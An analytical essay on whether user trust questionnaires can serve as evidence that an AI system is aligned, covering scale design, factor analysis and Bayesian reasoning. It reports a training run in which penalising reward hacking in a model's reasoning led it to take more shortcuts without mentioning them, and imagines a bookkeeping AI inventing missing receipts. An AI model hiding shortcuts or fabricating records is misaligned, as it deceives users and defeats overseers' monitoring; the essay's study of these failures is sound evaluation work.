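# Are self-reported trust scales valid evidence that an AI system is aligned?

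## What trust scales ask and what alignment means

A trust scale is a questionnaire that measures how much a person trusts a machine. The person rates a few statements about the system, such as that it is reliable, and a researcher combines the ratings into a single score. Researchers give these questionnaires to people who use chatbots, automated cars and medical apps, and developers often report the results. Alignment is a property of the system itself, the degree to which it pursues what its users and developers legitimately intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. People would have good reason to trust an aligned system, but they also come to trust things that are merely familiar or persuasive, so it is an open question whether a high or rising score is evidence of alignment.

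Suppose a company surveys users before and after updating its chatbot, and the mean trust score rises from 4.8 to 5.4 out of 7. The company has primarily learned something about its users. The score could have risen because the chatbot became more accurate or more honest, but also because it acquired a warmer tone, because users had another month to get used to it, or because people who disliked the old version left before the second survey.

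### Trust and its neighbours

The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* list eleven definitions of trust used across 80 studies, and the most common appears in only nine of those studies. It comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. It defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because someone who already knows what the system will do, or who has nothing to lose, doesn't need to trust it.

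Calling trust an attitude separates it from behaviour. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, which means using a system, delegating to it or following its advice, is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Studies that compare stated trust with behaviour find many cases where the two differ.

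The other often-cited definition comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The two definitions are broadly compatible. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, proposes treating the attitude as something a person weighs against perceived risk, with the willingness as the result.

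Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which one party trusts another. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trustee seems to want to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. They use the example of an employee looking for a mentor to show that a person can have some of these qualities without the others. A manager with excellent skills and a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to the employee, and might use a confided mistake for the company's benefit. A kind manager who lacks ability may do real damage by telling the wrong people about the mistake.

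Benevolence comes close to alignment, and Lee and See define it as the extent to which the trustee's motivations are "aligned with those of the trustor". The resemblance is limited because Mayer and colleagues are explaining why people trust. They need only the perceived level of integrity, whereas anyone asking about alignment needs the reasons behind that perception. Lee and See also adapt the three grounds for trust to machines, as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose corresponds to benevolence, and Lee and See note that users' beliefs about it often depend on whether someone has told them what the designers intended.

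Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to match a company's payments to its receipts. The system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would make trust in it well placed, including its accuracy, since it gets nearly every match right. She has checked thirty matches, found no mistakes and concluded that the system is competent and honest. That judgement is perceived trustworthiness. Her trust is the resulting attitude that the system will get her through the year-end accounts, and she relies on it when she files the accounts without opening the receipts. Now suppose that wherever a receipt is missing, the system generates a false one so that the totals agree, in files that nobody opens. The system is badly misaligned and much less trustworthy than she believes, but her judgement, trust, reliance and answers to any questionnaire stay the same. Conversely, a system that reported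 every gap truthfully but botched the arithmetic might be well aligned, and she would probably give it a poor score.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. One of their examples of poor calibration is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, draw calibration as a graph with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis, so that well-placed trust falls on the diagonal. They observe that computer scientists have studied the first axis and human-factors researchers the second. A trust scale measures only perceived trustworthiness, the vertical axis of this graph.

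### The questionnaires

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, searched publications from 1970 to June 2020 and counted thirty measures of trust in automation, although their tables list 29. Sixteen of those are self-report measures. The most common approach was to write a custom question, usually a single item such as "how much do you trust this system?" Among scales with a cited source, the most popular by far was the 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, referred to here as the Jian scale. It is also known as TIAS, TPA or the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation.

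The scale's items come from clusters of words that people associate with trust in machines. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, the respondent is suspicious of its intentions or outputs, the respondent is wary of it, and its actions will cause harm. The other seven cover the respondent's confidence in the system, ability to trust it, and familiarity with it, along with its integrity, dependability, reliability, and the security it provides.

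To get a single score, the researcher subtracts each of the five distrust ratings from 8 to reverse it, then averages all twelve numbers. For example, a user of the invented chatbot might rate the distrust statements 2, 2, 3, 4 and 2, which become 6, 6, 5, 4 and 6, and the trust statements 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 3. The total is 58, so her score is 4.8. After the update she is far more familiar with the chatbot (7, up from 3), less wary of it (2, down from 4) and slightly less suspicious (2, down from 3). Her other nine ratings, including how reliable, deceptive and principled she thinks the chatbot is, stay the same. The total is now 65 and her score is 5.4. These three changes account for the whole rise in the invented case, and more than half of it comes from the familiarity item.

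Several of the twelve statements bear on alignment. They cover deception, underhanded behaviour, suspect intentions, harmful outcomes and integrity, all of which matter to someone investigating a misaligned system. But a respondent can rate only what she has noticed, and a user who doesn't realise a system has deceived her has no reason to call it deceptive.

Shorter scales tend to lose even these items. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cut the Jian scale to the three statements that performed best statistically, so that researchers could administer it repeatedly without interrupting people's work: the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the respondent can trust it. The score on this short form, the S-TIAS, is the unweighted average of the three ratings. McGrath and colleagues note that the short form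 no longer includes integrity. In Schaefer's 40-item questionnaire on trust in robots, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do various things. Its short version also omits telling the truth and protecting people, but keeps following directions and performing exactly as instructed, according to the supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*.

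Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) mainly for robots and divided trust into a capacity half and a moral half. The item list in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) has sixteen words or short phrases. Eight concern performance, including "capable", "skilled", "predictable" and "consistent". The moral eight include "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity". Sensibly, respondents may skip any item they think does not apply to the machine, as many might with "candid" when rating a parking assistant. A second version, in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* version 2 (2024), has 20 items and adds benevolence. Even so, half of the original measure has little to do with alignment, since a chatbot that always flattered its users would deserve top ratings for "predictable"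 and "consistent".

Two other questionnaires appear often, and Kohn and colleagues' review includes both. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 items on reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, trust itself and the developers' intentions. The items on intentions are unusual and relevant to alignment, but well-meaning developers can still build a system that does not do what they intended. The Trust in Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, has nine items on how well respondents understand the system and how well it performs.

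| Instrument | Items | Competence | Honesty or integrity | Goodwill or intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Yes | Deception, underhandedness, integrity | Suspicion of intent, expected harm |
| S-TIAS | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| MDMT | 16 | Eight items | Eight items on sincerity and ethics | Benevolence, in version 2 only |
| Körber | 19 | Yes | Not a listed theme | Intentions of the developers |
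| TOAST | 9 | Yes, plus understanding | Not a listed theme | Not a listed theme |
| Single item | 1 | Respondent decides | Respondent decides | Respondent decides |

Intention to use has no column because these instruments mostly leave it out. Researchers who want it add separate items, as McGrath and colleagues did when they asked people to rate whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Some older scales don't clearly separate trust from intention to use. Madsen and Gregor's 25-item Human-Computer Trust scale has a set of items on "faith", which include being confident that the system's advice is correct when it is unusual and believing the system over oneself when in doubt. Agreeing with these items raises the trust score, but they describe some of the worst habits a user could have with a system that has a hidden fault.

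The emphasis on competence goes back to early models of trust in automation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe those models as centred on reliability, capability and predictability, with inferred intentions and ethics added later as AI advanced. That focus was reasonable for a pump controller, which has few ways of failing other than malfunctioning, but it is harder to justify for language models. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, a preprint about a questionnaire for language models, warns that their text can simulate expertise and empathy and so blur the boundary between informing people and persuading them. Users' ratings of a language model's competence are therefore partly ratings of how it writes.

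Newer questionnaires have items that are closer to alignment. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) includes the statements that an AI system exists to help users rather than to serve selfish interests, and that it does not misuse the advantages it has over them. The second statement is a fair plain-language description of one part of alignment, but an ordinary user has almost no way to check whether it is true.

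### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by several standards, and a scale can meet one while failing another. A scale is reliable if its scores are consistent. People who agree with one item should tend to agree with the others, and the same person should get a similar score on another day if nothing relevant has changed. Lee and See report that Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, an older measure of people's general readiness to trust others, scored 0.76 for consistency among its items and 0.56 for consistency between two sittings seven months apart, where 1 would be perfect. Human-factors papers also use "reliability" to mean how often an AI system is correct, which is a separate property. A trust scale can give consistent scores even if the system being rated is erratic.

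Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is meant to measure. A trust scale lacks it if the score mostly tracks something else, such as liking for the interface. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they look for indirect evidence, such as whether scores correlate with other measures that theory connects to trust. McGrath and colleagues checked the Jian scale against people's general tendency to trust machines. The questionnaire studies address how well the scale does on such checks and whether trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension.

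Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an independently measured outcome. McGrath and colleagues used people's intentions to follow the system's advice, reported in the same survey as their trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) compared ratings of an AI system that performed well with ratings of one that failed. Both are sensible ways to test a trust scale, but a scale could pass both and still provide no evidence of alignment, because neither outcome is alignment. To validate a trust score as a measure of alignment, someone would have to compare it with an independent finding about the system's conduct, such as the results of inspecting the files in the bookkeeper's case.

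### Measures other than questionnaires

Trust can also be measured by watching what people do. Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures, including how often people follow a system's recommendations, whether they delegate tasks to it, how often they double-check its work, and how much money they stake on it in an economic game. These measures avoid the faults of self-report, which interrupts the task and depends on memory and introspection. But behaviour depends on workload and risk as well as trust. A busy operator may follow the system because there is no time to do anything else, and people generally become more self-reliant when the risk is high. Kohn and colleagues therefore advise pairing behavioural measures with questionnaires.

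The review covers four physiological measures: skin conductance, eye movements, heart rate and brain activity. Eye tracking is the most established. People who trust a system look at it less often. The review advises against using skin conductance or heart rate as a primary measure because both respond to stress from any source.

Switching from questionnaires to behavioral or physiological measures gives limited help in judging alignment, because gaze, heart rate and decisions to delegate are also facts about the user. Combined team performance, the joint success of person and machine, is a partial exception because it also depends on how well the machine works. But Kohn and colleagues accept it as a stand-in for trust only in tightly controlled experiments where the researchers already know that the system is reliable.

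## The argument from a trust score to alignment

A company that treats its rising trust score as evidence of alignment is inferring the start of a causal chain from its end. Some of the system's dispositions produce cues that users can observe. Users judge the system by these cues, their judgement affects how far they trust it, and their trust affects the numbers they choose on a questionnaire. The company sees only the numbers. They are evidence about the system's dispositions only if every step in the chain preserves some information about the step before.

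Educational testing has a well-developed method for examining arguments of this kind. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validity as belonging to a particular interpretation or use of a score, so a questionnaire can't be valid in general. For example, a trust score might predict very well which customers will cancel their subscriptions and still be useless for finding out whether the chatbot misleads them. Anyone who wants to use a score therefore has to state the claims that lead from people's answers to the conclusion, and check each claim against evidence.

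### From the rating back to the system

The rating reflects trust only if people have some trust to report. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing is at stake. They examined the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language models' decisions, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and potential harm for a question about trust to be meaningful.

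The questionnaire also has to ask about trust itself. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues say in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) that the Jian scale mixes judgements of the system with trust. They think its familiarity item measures neither, since a person could trust an unfamiliar system. For a cleaner measure, they point to a workplace questionnaire by Mayer and Davis, in which employees say whether they wish they had a good way to keep an eye on top management.

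Trust, in turn, has to reflect a judgement of the system. Schlicker and colleagues picture that judgement as a circle that starts full of uncertainty. As a person learns about the system, signs that it is trustworthy fill one part of the circle and signs that it isn't fill another. She trusts the system once the favourable part passes a threshold, which is lower for people who are generally more willing to trust machines. Two users with the same opinion of a chatbot can therefore report different levels of trust.

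In the same paper, Schlicker and colleagues set out the trustworthiness assessment model (TrAM), which focuses on the steps between the system and the user's judgement. They argue that nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as outputs, response times, the manual, the company's logo or a colleague's opinion. For the inference to be accurate, the cues must be relevant, meaning they vary with the system's real qualities, and available to the user. The user must then notice them and weigh them appropriately.

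Users often miss cues or misjudge how much weight to give them. A developer may put information about the training data behind a link that hardly anyone sees. Laypeople seem to give a few experiences of their own more weight than the results of large-scale tests, and an error in the first days of use damages their opinion more than the same error later. These mistakes can raise or lower the trust score.

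Irrelevant cues are a bigger problem for the company's argument, because developers control many of them. A human-like manner tends to raise trust, and a developer can give one to any system, whatever its capabilities. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of how people perceive a university's chatbot and ChatGPT, uses the TrAM and gives interface design as an example of a cue that can strongly influence perceived trustworthiness even though it is less closely tied to the system's qualities. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns developers about "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" for the same reason. Some of these cues may predict quality for a while. Jacovi and colleagues note that a good interface and a good model tend to go together because well-funded developers can afford both. But redesigning the interface doesn't improve the model, and a user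 who trusts the system because of its interface will trust it just as much if the model gets worse.

Other people's opinions are also cues, including published trust scores. If the company advertises that customers rate its chatbot 5.4 out of 7, some of next quarter's respondents will have seen the advertisement, and their ratings will partly reflect the earlier ones.

The weaknesses of the links compound. In a simple linear chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations at each link. Four links connect dispositions to ratings. If each had a fairly strong correlation of 0.8, the overall correlation would be 0.41. If the correlation between dispositions and cues were only 0.1 and the others stayed at 0.8, the overall correlation would be 0.05.

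### Misalignment that leaves no cue

The link from dispositions to cues is likely to be weak for alignment in particular. Inaccuracy often becomes obvious, as when an automated forecast predicts sunshine and it rains. But alignment includes how a system behaves when nobody is monitoring it, which users by definition don't see. Users who ask a question because they lack expertise may also be unable to check the answer. Some harms fall on people who never use the system, and some failures occur only in rare circumstances.

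If the bookkeeper's system invents a missing receipt for one payment in 200, thirty random checks have an 86% chance of missing every such payment. Even if she checks one, she will find a receipt that matches. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a justified assessment, which makes proper use of the available cues, from an accurate one. Her good opinion of the system is arguably justified, but it is wrong, and training her to read cues better would not help.

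People may also forget about faults they have been warned of but haven't met. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a road study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Drivers tended to forget the limitations they had not encountered on the road. Their trust grew through real experience, but only of the situations on one route.

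Training can also remove a cue while leaving the underlying behaviour in place. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, which the model produces before its answer. Reward hacking means earning a good score on a task without doing it as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

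Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

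Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. Google's researchers saw the decline because they also examined the solutions. Ordinary users rarely have a second source of evidence, and many never read the reasoning. The run did not involve trust ratings, and a penalty applied directly to reasoning is a stronger pressure than a customer survey. But any cue that users reward or punish could also improve while behaviour gets worse.

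### How much a rise in trust is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a rise in trust counts as evidence for or against alignment. It is the probability of the rise if the system is aligned divided by the probability of the rise if it is not. A ratio above 1 favours alignment, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the rise is uninformative. The odds of alignment after observing the rise are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

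Suppose, with invented numbers and treating alignment as a yes-or-no matter, that 700 of 1,000 similar systems are aligned. The company therefore starts out 70% confident that its own system is aligned. Suppose also that trust scores rise for 80% of aligned systems and 30% of misaligned ones. Scores would then rise for 560 aligned systems and 90 misaligned ones. A rising score would be useful evidence, because it would increase the company's confidence from 70% to about 86% (560 in 650).

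The 30% figure is based on the assumption that users usually notice when something is wrong. If most misalignment is invisible to them, trust might rise for 75% of misaligned systems, and the same rise in the score would lift the company's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.71. If misaligned systems are better at gaining users' trust, and trust rises for 90% of them, confidence should fall to about 0.67.

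| Chance of a rise if aligned | Chance of a rise if misaligned | Likelihood ratio of a rise | Probability of alignment after a rise | Probability of alignment after no rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The last column is a useful check on anyone who cites a trust score. If a rise is strong evidence of alignment, then a failure to rise must be evidence against it, and in the most favourable case it should cut the company's confidence to 0.40. A company that would cite a rise but wouldn't lower its confidence after a flat score doesn't believe that the score is strong evidence.

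Surveying more people does not make a trust score better evidence of alignment if none of them can see the relevant conduct. Ten thousand respondents can measure a rise in trust much more precisely than a hundred can, but their answers aren't ten thousand independent tests of the system, because they are all responding to the same limited set of cues.

The ratio also shrinks when developers optimise for the score. In the most favourable case again, suppose the company builds five versions of its chatbot, surveys users of each, and releases one that raised trust. For simplicity, assume that the versions are either all aligned or all misaligned, and that their results are independent. If they are aligned, the chance that at least one raises trust is almost 100%. If they are misaligned, it is 83%, because each of the five has a 30% chance. The ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.20, and finding a version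 that raised trust lifts the company's confidence to only 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a single attempt. With more versions, the ratio gets closer to 1.

Training a model on users' ratings is a much more intensive search of the same kind, because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever users rate highly. Some adjustments make the model more useful, while others make it more agreeable or more confident, and no one can tell which from the ratings alone. After enough training, a high score is likely whether or not the model is aligned. The ratio can drop below 1 if flattery and concealment earn higher ratings than honest service, because a model that admits its mistakes then scores lower than a misaligned one that hides them. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how well raters can check what they are rating.

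### Trust for the right reasons

In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill sets out her long-held view that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than aim for more trust. She is also sceptical of polls that ask whether people trust some profession, because the sensible reply is "to do what?" One might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Walker and colleagues take much the same view of trust in cars. They recommend that developers aim for calibrated trust, and complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology.

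For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model always means trusting it to uphold some contract, which is an explicit or implicit expectation about its behaviour, such as being accurate or not discriminating by race. A model can be trustworthy with respect to one contract and not another. The Jian scale's statement "I can trust the system" doesn't specify a contract, so a respondent may mean that the system is accurate while a reader of the results takes her to mean that it is honest.

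They also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would in principle change the trust. People can therefore have unwarranted trust in a good system. For example, someone who trusts an accurate model because it has an attractive interface is only lucky that the model doesn't let her down.

Jacovi and colleagues point out that asking users if they trust a system can't reveal whether that trust is warranted. They propose instead that researchers measure trust, change the system's real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

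This test is closely related to the likelihood ratio. Suppose an experimenter secretly switched the bookkeeper's system between one that invents missing receipts and one that reports them as missing, without changing what she sees on her screen. Her trust would stay the same, so a given score would be equally likely from either system and the ratio would be 1. Trust can be evidence of honesty only if a dishonest system would have led to a different level of trust.

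However, the experiment has to change the property that the trust score is being used as evidence for. If researchers make a model less accurate and trust falls, they have shown that users' trust responds to accuracy, at least for errors of that size and kind. This doesn't show whether trust would respond to deception. Most models also have faults that no experimenter has thought to plant, so these experiments can't test whether trust responds to them.

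### What users are in a position to judge

Institutions have good reasons to measure trust that have little to do with alignment. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, developed the TOAST questionnaire to measure operators' trust in automated systems. This is useful in military testing because even a system that performs well has little value if operators won't turn it on. Stanton and Jensen's draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), models a user's trust as depending on how the user perceives characteristics such as accuracy and security, and on how much each one matters for the task. Both projects treat trust as a fact about the user, which a trust score is well suited to measure.

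A more ambitious argument for trust scores is that an aligned system is supposed to serve people's legitimate goals, and people themselves know best what those goals are. If an expert panel declared a system aligned while most of its users felt badly served, the panel would need to explain the discrepancy. The TrAM gives this argument some support, because Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. For example, a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be trustworthy enough for a novice who is less accurate alone, but not for an expert who is more accurate.

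But people can have authority over the standard without knowing whether the system meets it. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both require a system to classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. The system is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first person. Neither could discover this by using it a few times. They would need test results broken down by skin colour, and until then both might reasonably give the system the same trust score. Users also have no special authority over harm to third parties, who don't fill in the survey.

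Users provide stronger evidence when they report something specific. Suppose that 2% of aligned systems and 20% of misaligned ones attract a wave of detailed complaints about deception. If confidence in alignment again starts at 0.70, such a wave should lower it to 0.19, while the absence of one should raise it only to 0.74. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic if most misalignment goes unnoticed and aligned systems seldom attract such complaints. A company that averages all survey answers into one score may lose this information, because a few hundred people who caught the chatbot lying will barely change the mean of a large survey.

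Another argument for trust scores concerns legitimacy. If a benefits agency uses an AI system to assess claims, the claimants' informed trust is arguably part of what entitles the agency to use the system on them. Widespread distrust among people who understood the system's record would be a serious objection even if its decisions were accurate. This seems right, but the trust has to be informed, and claimants who don't know how often the system wrongly rejects people like them can't give informed trust, however highly they score it. Before the trust score could count towards legitimacy, the agency would need evidence about the system's conduct from independent tests, and would have to tell claimants the results.

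## Questionnaire studies: do the scales measure one thing reliably?

The last link in the company's argument is between a user's trust and the numbers she picks on the questionnaire. Researchers can test this link using psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, without knowing whether the system is aligned. Much of the work concerns the Jian scale because so many other studies depend on it.

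### Building the Jian scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their scale from words rather than from people's experience with a particular machine. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, a study of a translation of the scale, lists their methods as word elicitation, a questionnaire and paired comparison. People supplied words they connected with trust, rated how closely words related to trust and distrust, and judged how similar paired words were. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, to sort the words into families, and turned these into the twelve statements.

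That last step is poorly documented. The HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, rates the scale 46% because the original paper meets six of its 13 guidelines. The paper doesn't define trust, measure reliability or test validity. The database's reviewers call several of the steps non-standard, including how the researchers generated the items and chose the number of factors. The paper also doesn't explain how single words became full statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. The clusters behind the factors also seem to match the ones for trust between people.

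A low mark for the original paper doesn't make the scale a bad one, since others could test it later, and several have. But the paper's conclusion that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension has caused trouble ever since. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, note that Jian and colleagues based it on correlations of -0.95 to -0.96 between the two. This is why researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average them with the rest. However, those correlations came from ratings of words. People may agree that "loyalty" goes with trust and "deceit" with distrust, and still feel both trust and distrust towards the same chatbot.

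### One factor or two

Factor analysis is the standard way to find out how many things a questionnaire measures. In a school test with ten sums and ten spellings, for example, pupils who get one sum right tend to get the others right, and the same goes for the spellings, but doing well on the sums is a weaker sign of doing well on the spellings. A factor analysis would suggest from these correlations alone that the test measures two abilities. It also gives each item a loading on each factor, which is roughly how strongly the item is related to that factor. An exploratory analysis estimates the number of factors from the data. A confirmatory analysis tests a proposed structure by comparing the correlations it implies with the observed ones.

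Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the Jian scale and a newer eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues in 2023. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* reports that the fit for the Jian scale was acceptable only with separate factors for trust and distrust, and only after the researchers removed some items. Their participants rated a single low-risk AI system that estimated real estate values and always behaved well, so the study couldn't show how the scale works when people have a reason to distrust the system.

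To fill this gap, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues ran a larger experiment, publishing their hypotheses in advance. They recruited US residents online and kept 1,485 after removing careless respondents. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system worked properly and the other failed. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the failing one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants completed the Jian scale and several other questionnaires.

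The table shows how well three versions of the scale fit the 2,970 sets of answers. The SRMR summarises the gap between the correlations a model implies and those in the data. The RMSEA also measures misfit but adjusts for the model's complexity, and the CFI measures improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated. The column headings give the researchers' target values. The third version comes from *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, a preprint of the same study.

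| Version of the Jian scale | RMSEA (below 0.06) | SRMR (0.08 or less) | CFI (0.95 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, 12 items | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Two factors, 12 items | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Two factors, without "wary" and "familiar" | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |

The single-factor model meets none of the fit criteria. The two-factor model fits much better, but its RMSEA is still well above the cutoff. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should report separate scores for trust and distrust and never combine them.

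*Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* also found two factors in a sample of 310 Chinese adults and confirmed them in another 508, although it presents this as a replication of the original scale. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, re-analysed older data on trust in machines using two factors. It now seems fairly well established that the twelve items don't form a single dimension.

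The reason the trust and distrust items split is less certain, because the five distrust statements are also the five negative ones, and some people respond differently to negative wording whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that such effects have produced spurious factors in questionnaires on usability and website design, but argue that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust and that the two relate differently to mood. In the preprint's analysis, positive feelings correlated at 0.40 with trust but only -0.14 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at -0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. This is some evidence that trust and distrust are distinct, but the mood questionnaire also divides into pleasant and unpleasant words, so wording could explain some of the pattern. A better test would mix the wording by including distrust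 items that a suspicious person would reject, such as "the system hides nothing from me".

### Two dimensions in one score

If trust and distrust are separate, averaging them hides differences between users. Suppose a newcomer to a chatbot has no real opinion of it and averages 2 on both the trust and the distrust statements. An experienced user averages 5 on trust, because the chatbot writes good poems, and 6.2 on distrust, because she has caught it inventing scientific references. Once the distrust ratings are reversed, as is usual, both users get a combined score of 3.7. Scharowski and colleagues, who use the same example of poems and references, think a user with high trust and high distrust may have well-calibrated attitudes, since she knows what the chatbot is good for.

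The combined score can also rise while users become more suspicious. If an update raises each of the seven trust ratings and each of the five distrust ratings by one point, the score goes up by about 0.17. The company would then report that trust had improved, although users rated the system as more deceptive as well as more dependable. Most of the statements that bear on alignment are among the five on distrust, so anyone using the scale to assess alignment should look at the distrust score first.

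The distrust score doesn't cleanly measure suspected misconduct either. Average distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one. Two of the five statements describe the system as deceptive or underhanded, but a chatbot that openly gets an easy question wrong isn't obviously hiding anything. If the bad chatbot's ratings on those two had stayed at 2.31, the other three would have had to average about 6.5 out of 7. More probably, many people took incompetence as a sign of dishonesty. The integrity item raises a similar doubt, because in the preprint's analysis it loads on the same factor as the dependability and reliability items. A system could presumably improve its honesty ratings by making fewer mistakes.

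Whether the invented user's trust rose also depends partly on which version of the study an analyst follows. The preprint recommends dropping "wary", which loads about equally on both factors, and "familiar", because the two factors explain only a quarter of the variation in answers to it, compared with about 90% for "confident", "reliable" and "can trust". The published version reports no major problem with any item and keeps all twelve. "Wary" and "familiar" accounted for six-sevenths of the rise in her score from 4.8 to 5.4. Without them, her trust is 4.7 in both surveys and her distrust falls only from 2.25 to 2.

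### What a high alpha means

Researchers usually report a scale's consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the items agree more closely. In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 12 items with an average correlation of 0.40, this is 4.8 divided by 5.4, or 0.89. Three items with the same average correlation give 1.2 divided by 1.8, or 0.67. Scharowski and colleagues count anything above 0.80 as good, so only the longer scale passes, even though its items are no more closely related. The longer scale scores higher because quirks in people's answers to single items tend to cancel out across more items.

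A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. Suppose the 12 items measure two nearly unrelated attitudes, with six items for each. Items for the same attitude correlate at 0.70, and items for different attitudes correlate at 0.15. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 are for the same attitude and 36 are for different ones, so the average correlation is again 0.40 and alpha is again 0.89, the same as for a scale that measures one attitude. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reports a real case, in which the whole 12-item scale had alphas of 0.89 and 0.85 despite clear evidence of two factors.

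Alpha also doesn't depend on what the items are about. Twelve statements about the pleasantness of a chatbot's voice would get 0.89 if their average correlation were 0.40. Pursuing a high alpha can even lead researchers to drop questions about alignment. Three near-synonyms that correlate at 0.90 have an alpha of 0.96. If a researcher instead asks whether a system is accurate, whether it admits mistakes and whether it treats third parties fairly, the answers might correlate at 0.30, because a system can do one without the others. Alpha would then be 0.56, and a reviewer might tell her to drop the items that don't fit. The three statements that McGrath and colleagues kept for the S-TIAS are the same three that the two factors explain best in the preprint's data, which makes the short form efficient but leaves little room for it to pick up anything the factors don't capture.

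### Skewed, altered and mismatched scales

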